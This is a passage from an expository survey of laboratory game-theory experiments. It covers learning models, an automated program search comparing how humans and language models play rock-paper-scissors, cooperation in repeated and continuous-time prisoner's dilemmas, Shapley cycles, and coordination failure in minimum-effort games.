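An opponent can gain a lot from even a little predictability. Column players lost 41.9 per cent of rounds. They would have lost only 35 per cent by playing the King every time, because Row players used the King too rarely. They would have lost 33.2 per cent by best responding to EWA's forecast in each round, and 30.8 per cent by best responding to the network's. The calculation treats each round separately and does not allow for Row players noticing and changing their play.

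The network's advantage appeared only in a very large sample. With fewer than 200 pairs to learn from, it predicted worse than the conventional models, and with 400 it was barely ahead. EWA, which has eight parameters, stopped improving at about 400 pairs. Most laboratory experiments have 200 pairs or fewer, so the fact that earlier studies found no clearly better model than EWA is weak evidence that none exists.

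Hirasawa and colleagues used simpler, interpretable machine-learning models to find out what the network had learned. The results pointed to streaks, which are runs of rounds in which a player keeps choosing or avoiding a card. For example, Row players chose an Ace 18 per cent of the time after playing one, compared with about 25 per cent after playing any other card. Adding a player's own streaks over the last four rounds to EWA raised its share of the network's improvement to 83 per cent for Row and 75 per cent for Column. Adding the opponent's streaks and looking back 13 to 15 rounds raised it to 96 and 93 per cent.

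The researchers had designed the extended model after seeing which models predicted these data best, so they also tested it on about 200 pairs who played later. Its share fell to 87 per cent for Row and 76 per cent for Column, which is still a large improvement. EWA's share fell to 19 per cent for Row, and for Column it predicted worse than the baseline. People in this game seem to be both learning which cards pay and trying to look random. EWA models only the learning and treats the attempts to look random as independent noise, but people trying to look random don't make independent choices.

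The pooled estimates of δ, 0.39 for Row players and zero for Column players, are not a safe guide to how people learn. An estimate of zero would ordinarily suggest that Column players ignore forgone payoffs, but the model gives everyone in a role the same parameters, so Wilcox's objection applies. The model also omits the streaks.

### Searching for models automatically

Hirasawa and colleagues improved EWA by hand, while Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, automated the search for better models. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short computer programs and keeps those that score well. Programs scored higher if they were simpler and better at predicting the next move in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 participants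 played 300-round games against computer opponents, making 129,087 choices in total. Wang and colleagues had four language models play the same opponents under similar instructions and collected 90,000 choices from each.

The discovered programs predicted play better than a version of EWA that keeps separate attractions for every two-round history, both for people and for all four language models. For people, the programs did about as well as a recurrent network. They are also readable, and the simple ones that Wang and colleagues examined all combine a record of how well each move has paid with a forecast of the opponent's next move. For people, the record depends on what both players did in the previous round. The search, which started from a program that chose at random, therefore arrived at a combination of reinforcement and belief, as Camerer and Ho had.

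The programs differ mainly in how they forecast the opponent's next move. The one for people tracks only how often the opponent has played each move. The ones for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash track how often each move follows another, and the one for GPT 5.1 uses a still larger table. These three models, which newer ones have since overtaken, won more often than people did, mostly because they found the opponents' patterns sooner. By the end of the games, people were winning at a similar rate. The smaller GPT OSS 120B, whose program makes the same simple forecast as the one for people, got worse as the games went on. A program designed for people predicted the language models less well than their own programs did, and programs designed for the language models predicted people less well than the program for people did, so researchers cannot assume that language models can replace human subjects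 in such experiments.

Wang and colleagues attribute the higher win rates to the richer forecasts. This is plausible, but a player can also exploit simple patterns by keeping track of past payoffs. If an opponent usually follows Paper with Rock, playing Paper after the opponent's Paper will have won often, and a player can learn to do it without predicting Rock. The people and the language models also never played one another. The programs describe an average player, so the problem of pooling applies here too.

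Salmon's problem also arises here, because for each kind of player the search produced many programs that predicted almost equally well but differed in complexity. Wang and colleagues chose the simplest one whose accuracy was within a small margin of the best. With a different margin, they might have chosen a program with a different forecast. They therefore present the programs as hypotheses about how people and language models play, supported by predictive accuracy, and not as descriptions of what goes on inside either.

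## Repeated prisoner's dilemmas: which of many equilibria people reach

Most of the games discussed so far have only one equilibrium, so experimenters could test whether play approaches it. When two people repeat a prisoner's dilemma with no known last round, mutual defection is an equilibrium, but mutual cooperation often is too, and so are many patterns in between.

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) used the payoffs below, with R set at 32, 40 or 48 points. The table lists Row's payoff first.

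| | Column: Cooperate | Column: Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Cooperate** | R, R | 12, 50 |
| **Row: Defect** | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

As in any prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more in a single round. Many later experiments use the same table, including *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026).

### An indefinite future in the laboratory

Experimenters have a computer decide at random after each round whether the game continues, because players who knew which round was last could reason backwards to constant defection. Subjects know the continuation probability, c. A game lasts 1/(1 − c) rounds on average, or two rounds if c = 1/2 and four if c = 3/4. The expected number of remaining rounds stays the same however long a pair has played. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method in 1978.

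Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, argue that subjects don't behave as if they expect a last round, despite critics' objection that they know a session can't go on forever. In games of known length, cooperation drops close to zero in the final round, but there is no similar drop under random termination. Subjects also estimate the length of games well, with average guesses of 1.96 and 3.81 rounds when the correct answers were 2 and 4.

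Subjects play each repeated game with one partner, then switch partners for the next game. They can therefore reward and punish a partner within a game, and learn from one game to the next.

### When cooperation can be an equilibrium

Suppose your partner plays a strategy called Grim, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. If you always cooperate, you expect to earn R + cR + c²R + …, or R/(1 − c). If you defect from the start, you earn 50 once and 25 in every later round, or 50 + 25c/(1 − c) in total. Cooperating is at least as good when

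R ≥ 50(1 − c) + 25c, or c ≥ (50 − R)/25.

The continuation probability must therefore be at least 0.72 when R = 32, 0.40 when R = 40 and 0.08 when R = 48. No punishment is harsher than Grim's, so mutual cooperation can't be an equilibrium below these values.

Dal Bó and Fréchette tested each of the three values of R with c = 1/2 and c = 3/4. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium in every treatment except R = 32 with c = 1/2. In the other five, the folk theorem also allows any other feasible average payoffs of at least 25 points each, so average payoffs there can't refute the theory. An experiment can still test whether cooperation dies out where it is not an equilibrium. Where cooperation can be an equilibrium, the useful questions are which equilibrium people select and whether they stay there.

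### The belief threshold

The calculation above assumes you are certain your partner plays Grim. Suppose instead that your partner plays Grim with probability b and otherwise always defects. With R = 40 and c = 3/4, your expected totals are as follows.

| | Partner plays Grim | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You play Grim** | 160 | 87 |
| **You always defect** | 125 | 100 |

Grim earns 35 more than constant defection against another Grim player, and 13 less against a constant defector. If a player believes that the partner will play Grim with probability b, Grim is the better choice when 35b > 13(1 − b), so b must exceed 13/48, or about 27 per cent. Economists call the beliefs below this threshold the basin of attraction of always defecting. When the threshold is below one half, they call cooperation risk dominant, because Grim is then the best response to a partner who is equally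 likely to play either strategy.

The payoff for cooperating with a defector affects the threshold but not the equilibrium condition. If it were 0 instead of 12, the threshold would rise from 27 to 42 per cent, but cooperation would remain an equilibrium at the same continuation probabilities.

People can choose among far more than two strategies. But the threshold would be the same for tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last action, because it behaves like Grim against both of these partners.

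### How cooperation changes with experience

The 266 New York University students took part in 18 sessions, three for each treatment. Each session lasted a little over 50 minutes and included between 23 and 77 repeated games. The table gives the share of subjects who cooperated in the first round of a game and the estimated share who always defected late in the session.

| c | R | Belief threshold | Opened with cooperation, first game | Opened with cooperation, all games | Always defected, late games |
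|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | None | 34% | 10% | 92% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% | 78% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% | 53% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% | 65% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% | 11% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% | 0% |

The continuation probability made little consistent difference in the first game. With R = 40, fewer subjects cooperated when the probability was higher, the reverse of what the theory would suggest. Cooperation rates then diverged between treatments. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, opening cooperation fell from 29 per cent in games that began within the first ten rounds of a session to 5.5 per cent in those that began after about 110 rounds. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium but the threshold was above one half, the opening rate fell from 31 to 22 per cent. Where the threshold was below one half, the rate rose from 47 to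 71 per cent, although it fell in three of those nine sessions.

*Five Indefinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory* (Engle-Warnick, 2007) reports that defection increased over a session of twenty repeated games with c = 0.8, just above the 0.75 needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium. The threshold helps to explain this, because with those payoffs cooperating paid only if the partner was at least 67 per cent likely to be a conditional cooperator. Only half of the subjects cooperated at the start, so those who tried it would have lost money.

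Subjects seem to learn about the other people in the room. In the data Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled for their survey, subjects were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation if their last partner had done so. Cooperation also became more likely after a long game, by about six points for every ten extra rounds. The second effect is harder to justify, since the length of one game does not predict the length of the next.

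The survey also finds that always defecting, Grim and tit-for-tat account for most play in 15 of 17 treatments. So cooperation in these games usually comes with a threat to punish defection, as the theory requires, though the threat isn't always credible. For example, when R = 40 and c = 3/4, a tit-for-tat player facing another would earn more by overlooking a single defection than by retaliating and starting a cycle of alternating defections.

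### What the pooled data show

Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, which covers 2,415 subjects and 32 treatments from 15 papers, helps explain why early experiments found that the continuation probability had such small effects on cooperation. When Roth and Murnighan raised that probability from about 0.1 to 0.9, first-round cooperation rose only from 19 to 36 per cent, but their subjects played just one repeated game under each condition. For the same payoffs and continuation probabilities, the survey's estimates imply a rise from 49 to 62 per cent in a subject's first game and from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth.

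By the seventh game, 49 per cent of subjects opened with cooperation in treatments where it could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent where it could not. This comparison overstates the effect of equilibrium alone, because the first group includes treatments with very low belief thresholds. *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, by Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, separates out the treatments where cooperation was also risk dominant, using a larger collection of 161 sessions. Average cooperation was 10.5 per cent where it was not an equilibrium, 18.6 per cent where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and 53.6 per cent where it was both. The common assumption in economics that people will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it therefore predicts behaviour poorly.

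Risk dominance isn't enough to make cooperation common either; cooperation must be the better choice even for someone who seriously doubts that the partner will cooperate. In two of the survey's treatments with c = 0.875, the belief thresholds are about 5 and 35 per cent, so cooperation is risk dominant in both. Yet in the seventh game, 86 per cent of subjects opened with cooperation in the treatment with the lower threshold and only about a third did in the other. Among experienced subjects in games where cooperation is risk dominant, a threshold ten percentage points lower goes with roughly eleven points more cooperation. Above one half, the threshold makes no clear difference.

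The belief threshold is still an imperfect measure of this robustness. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, combined earlier data with new experiments on 240 people in Germany, covering continuation probabilities up to 0.95. With R = 32 and c = 0.9, the threshold is 22 per cent, and people cooperated in 36 per cent of rounds. With R = 40 and c = 0.75, the threshold is higher, at 27 per cent, yet people cooperated in 60 per cent of rounds.

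An alternative measure ranks this pair correctly. It is the amount by which c exceeds the value that would make the belief threshold exactly one half, which is 0.08 in the first case and 0.14 in the second. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder also found that it predicted slightly better than the threshold. Comparing the two cases isn't entirely fair, because subjects have time for fewer games when the games are longer, so they may not have finished learning.

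### Is doubt about the partner the cause?

The threshold could predict cooperation even if doubt about what others will do isn't the reason, since the payoffs that lower it also make cooperation more attractive in other ways. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) tested the explanation by changing the number of players. In most of its games, cooperation succeeds only if everyone cooperates. If cooperating is worthwhile only when there is at least a 27 per cent chance that all the others will cooperate, a single partner must be at least 27 per cent likely to do so, while three partners who decide independently must each be about 65 per cent likely.

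Larger groups did cooperate less in the long run. When the researchers also reduced the gain from defecting enough to offset the extra doubt, long-run cooperation did not change significantly. The model was much worse at predicting how people behaved in the first round.

In another treatment, groups of four needed only two cooperators to succeed. This made success easier but added uncertainty about who would cooperate, and people cooperated less than in the ordinary two-player game. The researchers also let subjects exchange messages before a game in which fewer than 1 per cent had opened with cooperation without them. With messages, that share rose to 95 per cent, and cooperation over the rest of the game was 80 per cent. Chat may do more than reduce doubt, for instance by making people feel bound by a promise, but the payoffs were the same, so they evidently had not been what prevented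 cooperation.

Altruism looks like a weaker explanation for cooperation. The survey found no robust link between the two in games where cooperation can be an equilibrium, and most subjects in one study said their main aim was to earn as many points as possible in the long run.

Doubt about what the other player will do can't fully explain people's choices. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) removed that doubt by telling people that they faced a computer playing Grim. People responded more strongly to the continuation probability than in games against other people, but only 1 to 3 per cent made the best choice in every round.

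### Whether groups stay where they arrive

Within a repeated game, the result of the first round tends to last. In the data that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder collected, people cooperated 97 per cent of the time after a round of mutual cooperation and 5 per cent after one of mutual defection. After a round in which only one player cooperated, each player cooperated about a third of the time.

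If everyone best responded to an accurate belief about the group, a share of conditional cooperators above the threshold would grow from one game to the next towards 100 per cent, and a share below it would shrink towards zero. Some groups approach these extremes, but many remain mixed. With R = 40 and c = 3/4, 61 per cent of opening choices were cooperative, far above the 27 per cent threshold. If everyone who opened by cooperating was a conditional cooperator, a constant defector would have earned about 16 points less per game than a cooperator. That is only ten cents, so defectors had little incentive to change.

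Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder reproduce these patterns with a simple reinforcement model. The higher a player's total payoff from a repeated game, the more likely the player is to open later games with the same action. In one example with c = 0.8, a new player opens with cooperation 43 per cent of the time. Five rounds of mutual cooperation raise this to 66 per cent. If the player instead exploits a cooperator once and then both players defect for four rounds, it falls to 31 per cent. Players who start out identical can therefore become habitual cooperators or defectors, depending on whom they meet first.

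In sessions it had not been fitted to, the model predicted average cooperation at least as well as more flexible machine-learning methods did. It also implies that the payoffs sometimes do not determine the long-run outcome. In games where cooperation is only moderately robust to doubt, 90 per cent of simulated cooperation rates after 10,000 repeated games fell between 0 and 79 per cent. For these games, three sessions per treatment are too few to show what cooperation rate groups usually reach.

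## Continuous-time experiments: faster cooperation and persistent cycles

In a repeated game with rounds, a player who cooperates with a defector has to wait for the next round to respond. Outside the laboratory, people can often respond sooner. In the early 1990s, for example, US airlines began to use a computer system that let them change fares quickly and watch their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, this helped them keep prices high, at a cost to consumers of up to $2 billion. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) removed the rounds from a prisoner's dilemma to test whether faster responses encourage cooperation.

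### How a continuous-time session works

In a continuous-time game, subjects can change their action at any moment and see their partner's changes almost at once. The payoff table lists rates instead of amounts, and subjects earn money at the listed rate for as long as a pair of actions lasts.

Friedman and Oprea's games lasted 60 seconds. Mutual cooperation paid each player 10 points per minute, and mutual defection paid 4 or 8, depending on the treatment. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 14 or 18 points per minute, while the cooperator earned nothing. If mutual defection paid 4 and both players cooperated for 45 seconds before defecting for the last 15, each would earn 7.5 + 1 = 8.5 points. Each point was worth 5 cents. A session had 32 games, and subjects started each one with a new partner and randomly chosen actions.

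One control treatment divided the minute into eight subperiods. Only a subject's last choice in each subperiod counted, and the partner saw it only when the subperiod ended. In the other control treatment, a single choice counted for the whole minute. The length of the game and the possible earnings were the same in every treatment, so the treatments differed only in how often people could respond.

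### Cooperation in 60-second games

The table gives the median share of the time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation, leaving out the first twelve games.

| Rate for defecting against a cooperator | Rate for mutual defection | Continuous time | Eight subperiods | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
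| All games | | 89% | 25% | 0% |

In continuous time, 95 per cent of the pairs that did not start out cooperating eventually cooperated, typically within three seconds. Most then kept cooperating until the last few seconds. When one player defected, the other usually followed about 0.6 seconds later, but pairs went back to cooperating after 85 per cent of the defections that came before the last ten seconds.

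Everyone knew when the game would end, so standard theory does not explain this cooperation. If people need some minimum time to react, the minute is a finite series of very short rounds, and backward induction leads to defection from the start. People's actions were about as far from Nash equilibrium as they could be, but play was very close to equilibrium in the sense that people could have gained very little by acting differently.

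### Why quick responses make cooperation cheap

Suppose both players are defecting, each earning 4 points a minute, and one of them tries cooperating. That player earns nothing until the partner follows or the player switches back. Each second costs 4/60 of a point, or a third of a cent. With eight subperiods, the shortest possible trial lasts 7.5 seconds and costs half a point, or 2.5 cents. Friedman and Oprea calculate that in continuous time a trial nearly always cost less than a cent. Defecting against a cooperator also rarely gained a player as much as a cent, because the partner responded so soon.

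The same arithmetic explains why cooperation did not unravel from the end. Suppose your partner plans to defect after 50 seconds. Your best response is to defect just before that, leaving your partner no time to react. If you cooperate until your partner defects, you lose (x + y − 10)τ points compared with the best response, where x is the payoff rate for defecting against a cooperator, y is the rate for mutual defection, and τ is the reaction time as a share of the game. With x = 18, y = 4 and a reaction time of 0.6 seconds, τ is 0.01 and you lose 0.12 points, or about half a cent. If you defect ten seconds before your partner would have, you lose 0.94 points. Waiting is therefore never much worse than the best response, while defecting early can lose you much more. With eight subperiods, waiting loses you 1.5 points, so you have more reason to defect first.

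Game theorists call a set of strategies an epsilon-equilibrium if nobody can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing their own. Friedman and Oprea used one class of these to derive a formula for the median share of time spent cooperating,

1 − √2 × xτ / (10 − y),

with no cooperation when the result is negative. They had already seen the results in the table when they derived it, so they ran three new sessions with between 2 and 60 subperiods, x = 18 and y = 4. The formula predicts no cooperation with 2 or 4 subperiods, 47 per cent with 8, 72 per cent with 15, 86 per cent with 30 and 93 per cent with 60. The observed medians were close to these predictions. Cooperation rose almost linearly as the subperiods got shorter, and with one-second subperiods it was near the continuous-time level.

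That is a good result for a formula with no parameter fitted to the new sessions. But the game has many other epsilon-equilibria, and Friedman and Oprea admit that they do not fully justify their focus on this class.

Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, found a similarly gradual effect in a game about when to act. In some settings, the version of Nash equilibrium that rules out empty threats predicts that any delay in responding, however short, will make people behave as they do in discrete rounds. In the experiment, people behaved much that way when delays were long, but much as they do in continuous time when delays were very short.

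### Fixed and random endings

*Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) compared games with fixed and random endings. Subjects in Bologna played 23 prisoner's dilemmas, each with a different partner, and could switch actions about six times a second. The games lasted 20 or 60 seconds, exactly when the ending was fixed and on average when it was random.

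In the 60-second games, people cooperated about two thirds of the time whether the ending was fixed or random. In the 20-second games, they cooperated 63 per cent of the time with a fixed ending but 52 per cent with a random one. Pedro Dal Bó found the opposite in 2005 in short games played in rounds, where a known ending reduced cooperation.

In the 60-second games with a fixed ending, cooperation lasted longer as subjects gained experience. On average, it broke down for good 17.7 seconds before the end in the first six games, but only 7.1 seconds before the end in the last five, so subjects were moving away from the outcome that backward induction predicts. Experience had the opposite effect in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, where 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection came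 earlier and earlier for about a week before its timing stabilised.

Bigoni and colleagues explain the effect of random endings by how people learn. A game with a random ending may last only a few seconds, and defection earns more than cooperation in a very short game. They calculate that someone who always defects against a conditional cooperator earns an average of 0.48 points per second in short games with a random ending and 0.14 in short games with a fixed one. Mutual cooperation earns 1 point per second. Because mutual defection earned nothing in this experiment and a defector's gain was the cooperator's loss, a player does better by conditionally cooperating only if they believe the chance that the other player is a conditional cooperator is above 48 per cent with a random ending, or 14 per cent with a fixed one.

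The explanation works only if people judge a strategy by its earnings per second, which gives a two-second game as much weight as a long one. But subjects' earnings depended on their total points, and on that basis the threshold with a random ending would be about 15 per cent, almost the same as with a fixed ending. A reinforcement model based on earnings per second fits the data well, so people may have learned this way and earned fewer points as a result.

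In another treatment, subjects knew how long each game would last, but the lengths varied exactly as they had in the short games with random endings. Average cooperation was 57 per cent, roughly halfway between the other two figures, so both the variation in length and its unpredictability seem to matter.

### Larger groups and a return to rounds

Continuous time had a much weaker effect on cooperation in groups of four than in two-person dilemmas. In *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-goods Experiment*, Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2012) had the groups contribute to a shared pot, either continuously for ten minutes or at ten set moments. The effect was apparently weaker because the groups had trouble coordinating. A likely reason is that a player who cuts contributions to punish one free-rider also punishes everyone else in the group, whereas a player in a pair can respond to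 the partner alone.

When Oprea and colleagues let the groups communicate, the median subject in continuous time contributed everything, with no decline over the ten minutes. Communication was less than half as effective when people could change their contributions only at set moments. Perhaps promises are easier to trust when everyone can see immediately whether others are keeping them.

These results all depend on players seeing each other's actions clearly. Bigoni and colleagues warn that imperfect observation could limit or even prevent cooperation between fast-moving players, as theoretical work suggests.

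Playing in continuous time can also affect how people later play in rounds. In *Fostering cooperation through continuous time experience in finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Cheng and Zhao (2025) had the same subjects play in both continuous time and rounds. Those who had already played in continuous time cooperated more in later games with rounds, both at the start and near the end. Playing with rounds first did not reduce cooperation in continuous time. The mix of strategies hardly changed, so subjects do not seem to have learned a new way to play.

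### Shapley's cycle and its time average

Players who reach mutual cooperation have a reason to maintain it. In rock-paper-scissors, no pair of actions is stable, because at least one player always wants to switch, however quickly they can respond.

In 1964 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley showed that in some three-action games of this kind, fictitious play never converges. The two players keep cycling through the same sequence of actions. Because every past round counts equally, a longer history takes longer to outweigh, so each run of one action lasts longer than the run before, and even the average frequencies never settle.

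If players give more weight to recent rounds, the runs stop getting longer. Play still cycles, but average play settles at a point that Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins named the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP). The TASP generally differs from the Nash equilibrium, so experimenters can use average play to test which theory predicts better.

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) designed two games for this purpose in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*. The table gives a player's payoff from each action.

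| | Unstable game: against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors | Stable game: against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 60 | 0 | 66 | 36 | 24 | 66 |
| **Paper** | 72 | 60 | 30 | 96 | 36 | 30 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 72 | 60 | 24 | 96 | 36 |

Both games have the same single equilibrium, in which players choose Rock 25 per cent of the time, Paper 25 per cent and Scissors 50 per cent, and earn 48 on average. They differ in what a draw pays. In the unstable game it pays almost as much as a win, which favours bunching on one action, while in the stable game it pays little more than a loss.

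Suppose a large population playing the unstable game always moves towards its current best response. When most people play Rock, Paper is best, so Paper spreads. Once 78 per cent play Paper, Scissors becomes equally profitable and the population turns towards Scissors. It turns towards Rock when 89 per cent play Scissors, and back towards Paper when 69 per cent play Rock. On a diagram of all possible mixtures, these turning points form the corners of a triangle, the game's Shapley polygon. Over a full cycle the shares average 24 per cent Rock, 31 per cent Paper and 45 per cent Scissors, and the average payoff is 51.1. In the stable game, a population following the same rule spirals towards the Nash equilibrium.

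### Tests with discrete rounds

In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, Engle-Warnick and Hopkins (2006) looked for such cycles in fixed pairs. Their 128 subjects in Montreal played either a stable or an unstable three-action game for 100 rounds. To discourage collusion, the experimenters showed subjects only their own payoffs, but subjects could look up every past choice.

Average play settled after about 25 rounds and was fairly close to equilibrium in both games. In the unstable game with high payoffs, for example, the three actions had shares of 31, 35 and 34 per cent, compared with 28, 33 and 39 in equilibrium. But these shares are closer to an even split, which a simple cycle would produce.

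The order of the choices did show cycles. In the unstable game, subjects chose each action 8 to 15 percentage points more often than usual when it was the best response to the opponent's last move. But they cycled about as much in the stable game, where learning theory predicts that cycles fade. Only the correlation between the two players' choices differed in the expected direction, growing over the session in the unstable game and weakening in the stable one.

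Cason and colleagues found somewhat clearer evidence in their earlier four-action experiment with random rematching. The TASP of the unstable version gives no weight to the fourth action, which makes up half of equilibrium play. If learning theory is right, raising the stakes in the unstable version should therefore make this action rarer, whereas if QRE is right, its share should move closer to one half. The action became rarer, although its share stayed well above zero.

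### Rock-paper-scissors in groups of eight

In the continuous-time experiment, Cason and colleagues put subjects in groups of eight, and each subject played against the average choice of the others for three minutes at a time. Subjects chose a mixture of actions by clicking on a triangle, whose colours showed how much every possible mixture would earn at that moment. The subject's mixture jumped to the clicked point in the instant treatment and moved there gradually in the slow treatment, taking ten seconds to get from one corner to another. Two control treatments divided the three minutes into 20 rounds, and subjects could choose mixtures in one and only pure actions in the other.

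The slow treatment produced clear cycles. In the unstable game, the average mixture circled the equilibrium about eight times in three minutes, always in the predicted direction. Cason and colleagues ran a mirror-image version in which the best responses follow one another in the opposite order, and the cycles reversed direction. The cycles were smaller than the theoretical triangle, as one would expect if people best respond imprecisely.

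Groups also kept cycling in the stable game, where play should have converged. These cycles were smaller and usually shrank with experience, but they did not disappear. Cason and colleagues suggest that people adjusted in steps large enough to overshoot the equilibrium. They developed this explanation after collecting the data, so it still needs a separate test.

Even so, average play was close to equilibrium. In the slow treatment of the stable game, the shares were 24, 27 and 50 per cent, compared with 25, 25 and 50 in equilibrium. The differences from equilibrium were statistically significant in every treatment, though small in most. In the unstable games, the TASP was closer to the observed averages than Nash equilibrium was in four of five treatments. The exception was the slow version of the original unstable game, where the shares were 23, 28 and 49 per cent. This result is awkward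 for the theory because the slow treatment matches its assumptions best. In the mirror-image game, which was also slow, average play matched the TASP almost exactly.

### Did the groups with discrete rounds also cycle?

Cason and colleagues reported weak or no cycles in the control treatments played in rounds. To count cycles, they drew a line on the diagram from the Nash equilibrium to the edge and recorded how often the average mixture crossed it in each direction. Their index is the number of crossings in the predicted direction minus the number in the opposite direction, divided by the total. It is 1 if every crossing is in the predicted direction and 0 if the two counts are equal.

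Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013), in *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, found two errors in the computer code, which miscalculated where a path met the line and ignored paths that stopped exactly on it. Cason and colleagues acknowledged the errors, but correcting them did not change the conclusion. In the stable game with rounds, the corrected index was 0.38 with mixtures and 0.13 with pure actions, neither significantly different from zero. In the unstable game with rounds, it was 0.79 in both cases, so the dispute concerns only the stable game.

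When Wang, Zhu and Xu moved the starting point of the line, the index in the stable game was 0.41 with mixtures and 0.14 with pure actions, both statistically significant. They argue that groups circle their own average mixture, not the Nash equilibrium. That is reasonable, since a line drawn from the wrong centre can miss small cycles. But they searched the whole diagram for starting points, and such a search will sometimes find a significant result by chance. The point they chose for pure actions has 40 per cent Paper, while the groups averaged 32 per cent. An index of 0.14 is also very small, with 4.1 crossings in the predicted direction per three-minute period and 3.3 in the other. The evidence for cycles in these groups is weak, particularly with pure actions, though 20 rounds leave little time for a cycle to appear.

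### How speed affects average play

Faster adjustment made the cycles in these groups more frequent. In the unstable game, the average mixture crossed the line in the predicted direction about 32 times per three minutes in the instant treatment and 8 times in the slow one. Faster adjustment also brought average play closer to equilibrium in the stable game, where the share of Scissors was 50 per cent in both continuous treatments but 46 and 43 per cent in the treatments with rounds. But at every speed, groups stayed further from equilibrium in the unstable game than in the stable one.

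Continuous time does not always produce cycles. In the hawk-dove game, each player wants to be aggressive if the other yields, but both do badly if neither yields. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011), subjects played this game in continuous time for 120 seconds per game. When the experimenters matched everyone within a single population, play converged closely to the symmetric mixed equilibrium.

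## Minimum-effort games: how groups get stuck

In a minimum-effort game, all the players prefer the same equilibrium and none can gain by leaving it, so they aren't tempted to defect as they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Yet large groups tend to converge to the equilibrium that is worst for everyone.

The game represents teamwork in which the slowest member holds up the rest, as when a report can't go out until the last section arrives. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil tested it in the laboratory in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Economists usually use "coordination failure" to mean that a group ends up with an outcome worse than its best equilibrium, even if that outcome is also an equilibrium.

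### The payoff rule

Each player chooses a level of effort and earns

a × (lowest effort in the group) − b × (own effort) + k,

where a is larger than b. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, gives the original values. Effort ran from 1 to 7, a was 20 cents, b was 10 cents, and a constant k of 60 cents kept payoffs positive. The table shows three of the seven levels.

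| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

If everyone chooses 4, each player earns $1.00. A player who moves up to 5 pays 10 cents more for effort but earns only 90 cents, because the minimum stays at 4. A player who moves down to 3 saves 10 cents on effort but loses 20 cents by lowering the minimum, and so also earns 90 cents. The same argument works at every level, so all seven common effort levels are equilibria. In general, choosing one step too high costs a player b, and choosing one step too low costs a − b.

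An extra step of effort earns the additional 20 cents only if everyone else goes at least as high, so it is worth taking only if the chance that they all will is above b/a, or one half. In a pair, the partner need only be more than 50 per cent likely to go that high, but in a group of 16 whose members choose independently, each of the other fifteen must be more than 95 per cent likely to do so.

### Large groups and pairs

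Van Huyck and his co-authors had groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University play ten rounds. After each round, the students learned only the group's lowest effort. Crawford reports that their choices varied widely at first and then fell quickly, and that 72 per cent of subjects reached the lowest level within the ten rounds. Weber (2006) reports in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that the minimum was 1 in all seven groups in every round after the third.

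Confusion about the payoffs can't explain why groups get stuck at low effort. When the experimenters made effort free, 84 per cent of subjects chose 7, the highest effort, immediately, and 96 per cent did by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 per cent were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds.

Some of the same people then played in the pairs described earlier. Fixed partners mostly climbed to the highest effort level, while effort showed no trend when partners changed. Weber collected results from several later experiments with seven effort levels, which show how quickly coordination deteriorates as groups grow.

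| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 in round five | Minimum of 2 to 6 | Minimum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The large groups are among the theory's better results if the only test is whether play converges to a Nash equilibrium. But the game has seven equilibria, and the theory does not predict which one players will reach. The most natural assumption is that they will reach the one they all prefer, whereas the large groups ended up at the worst one.

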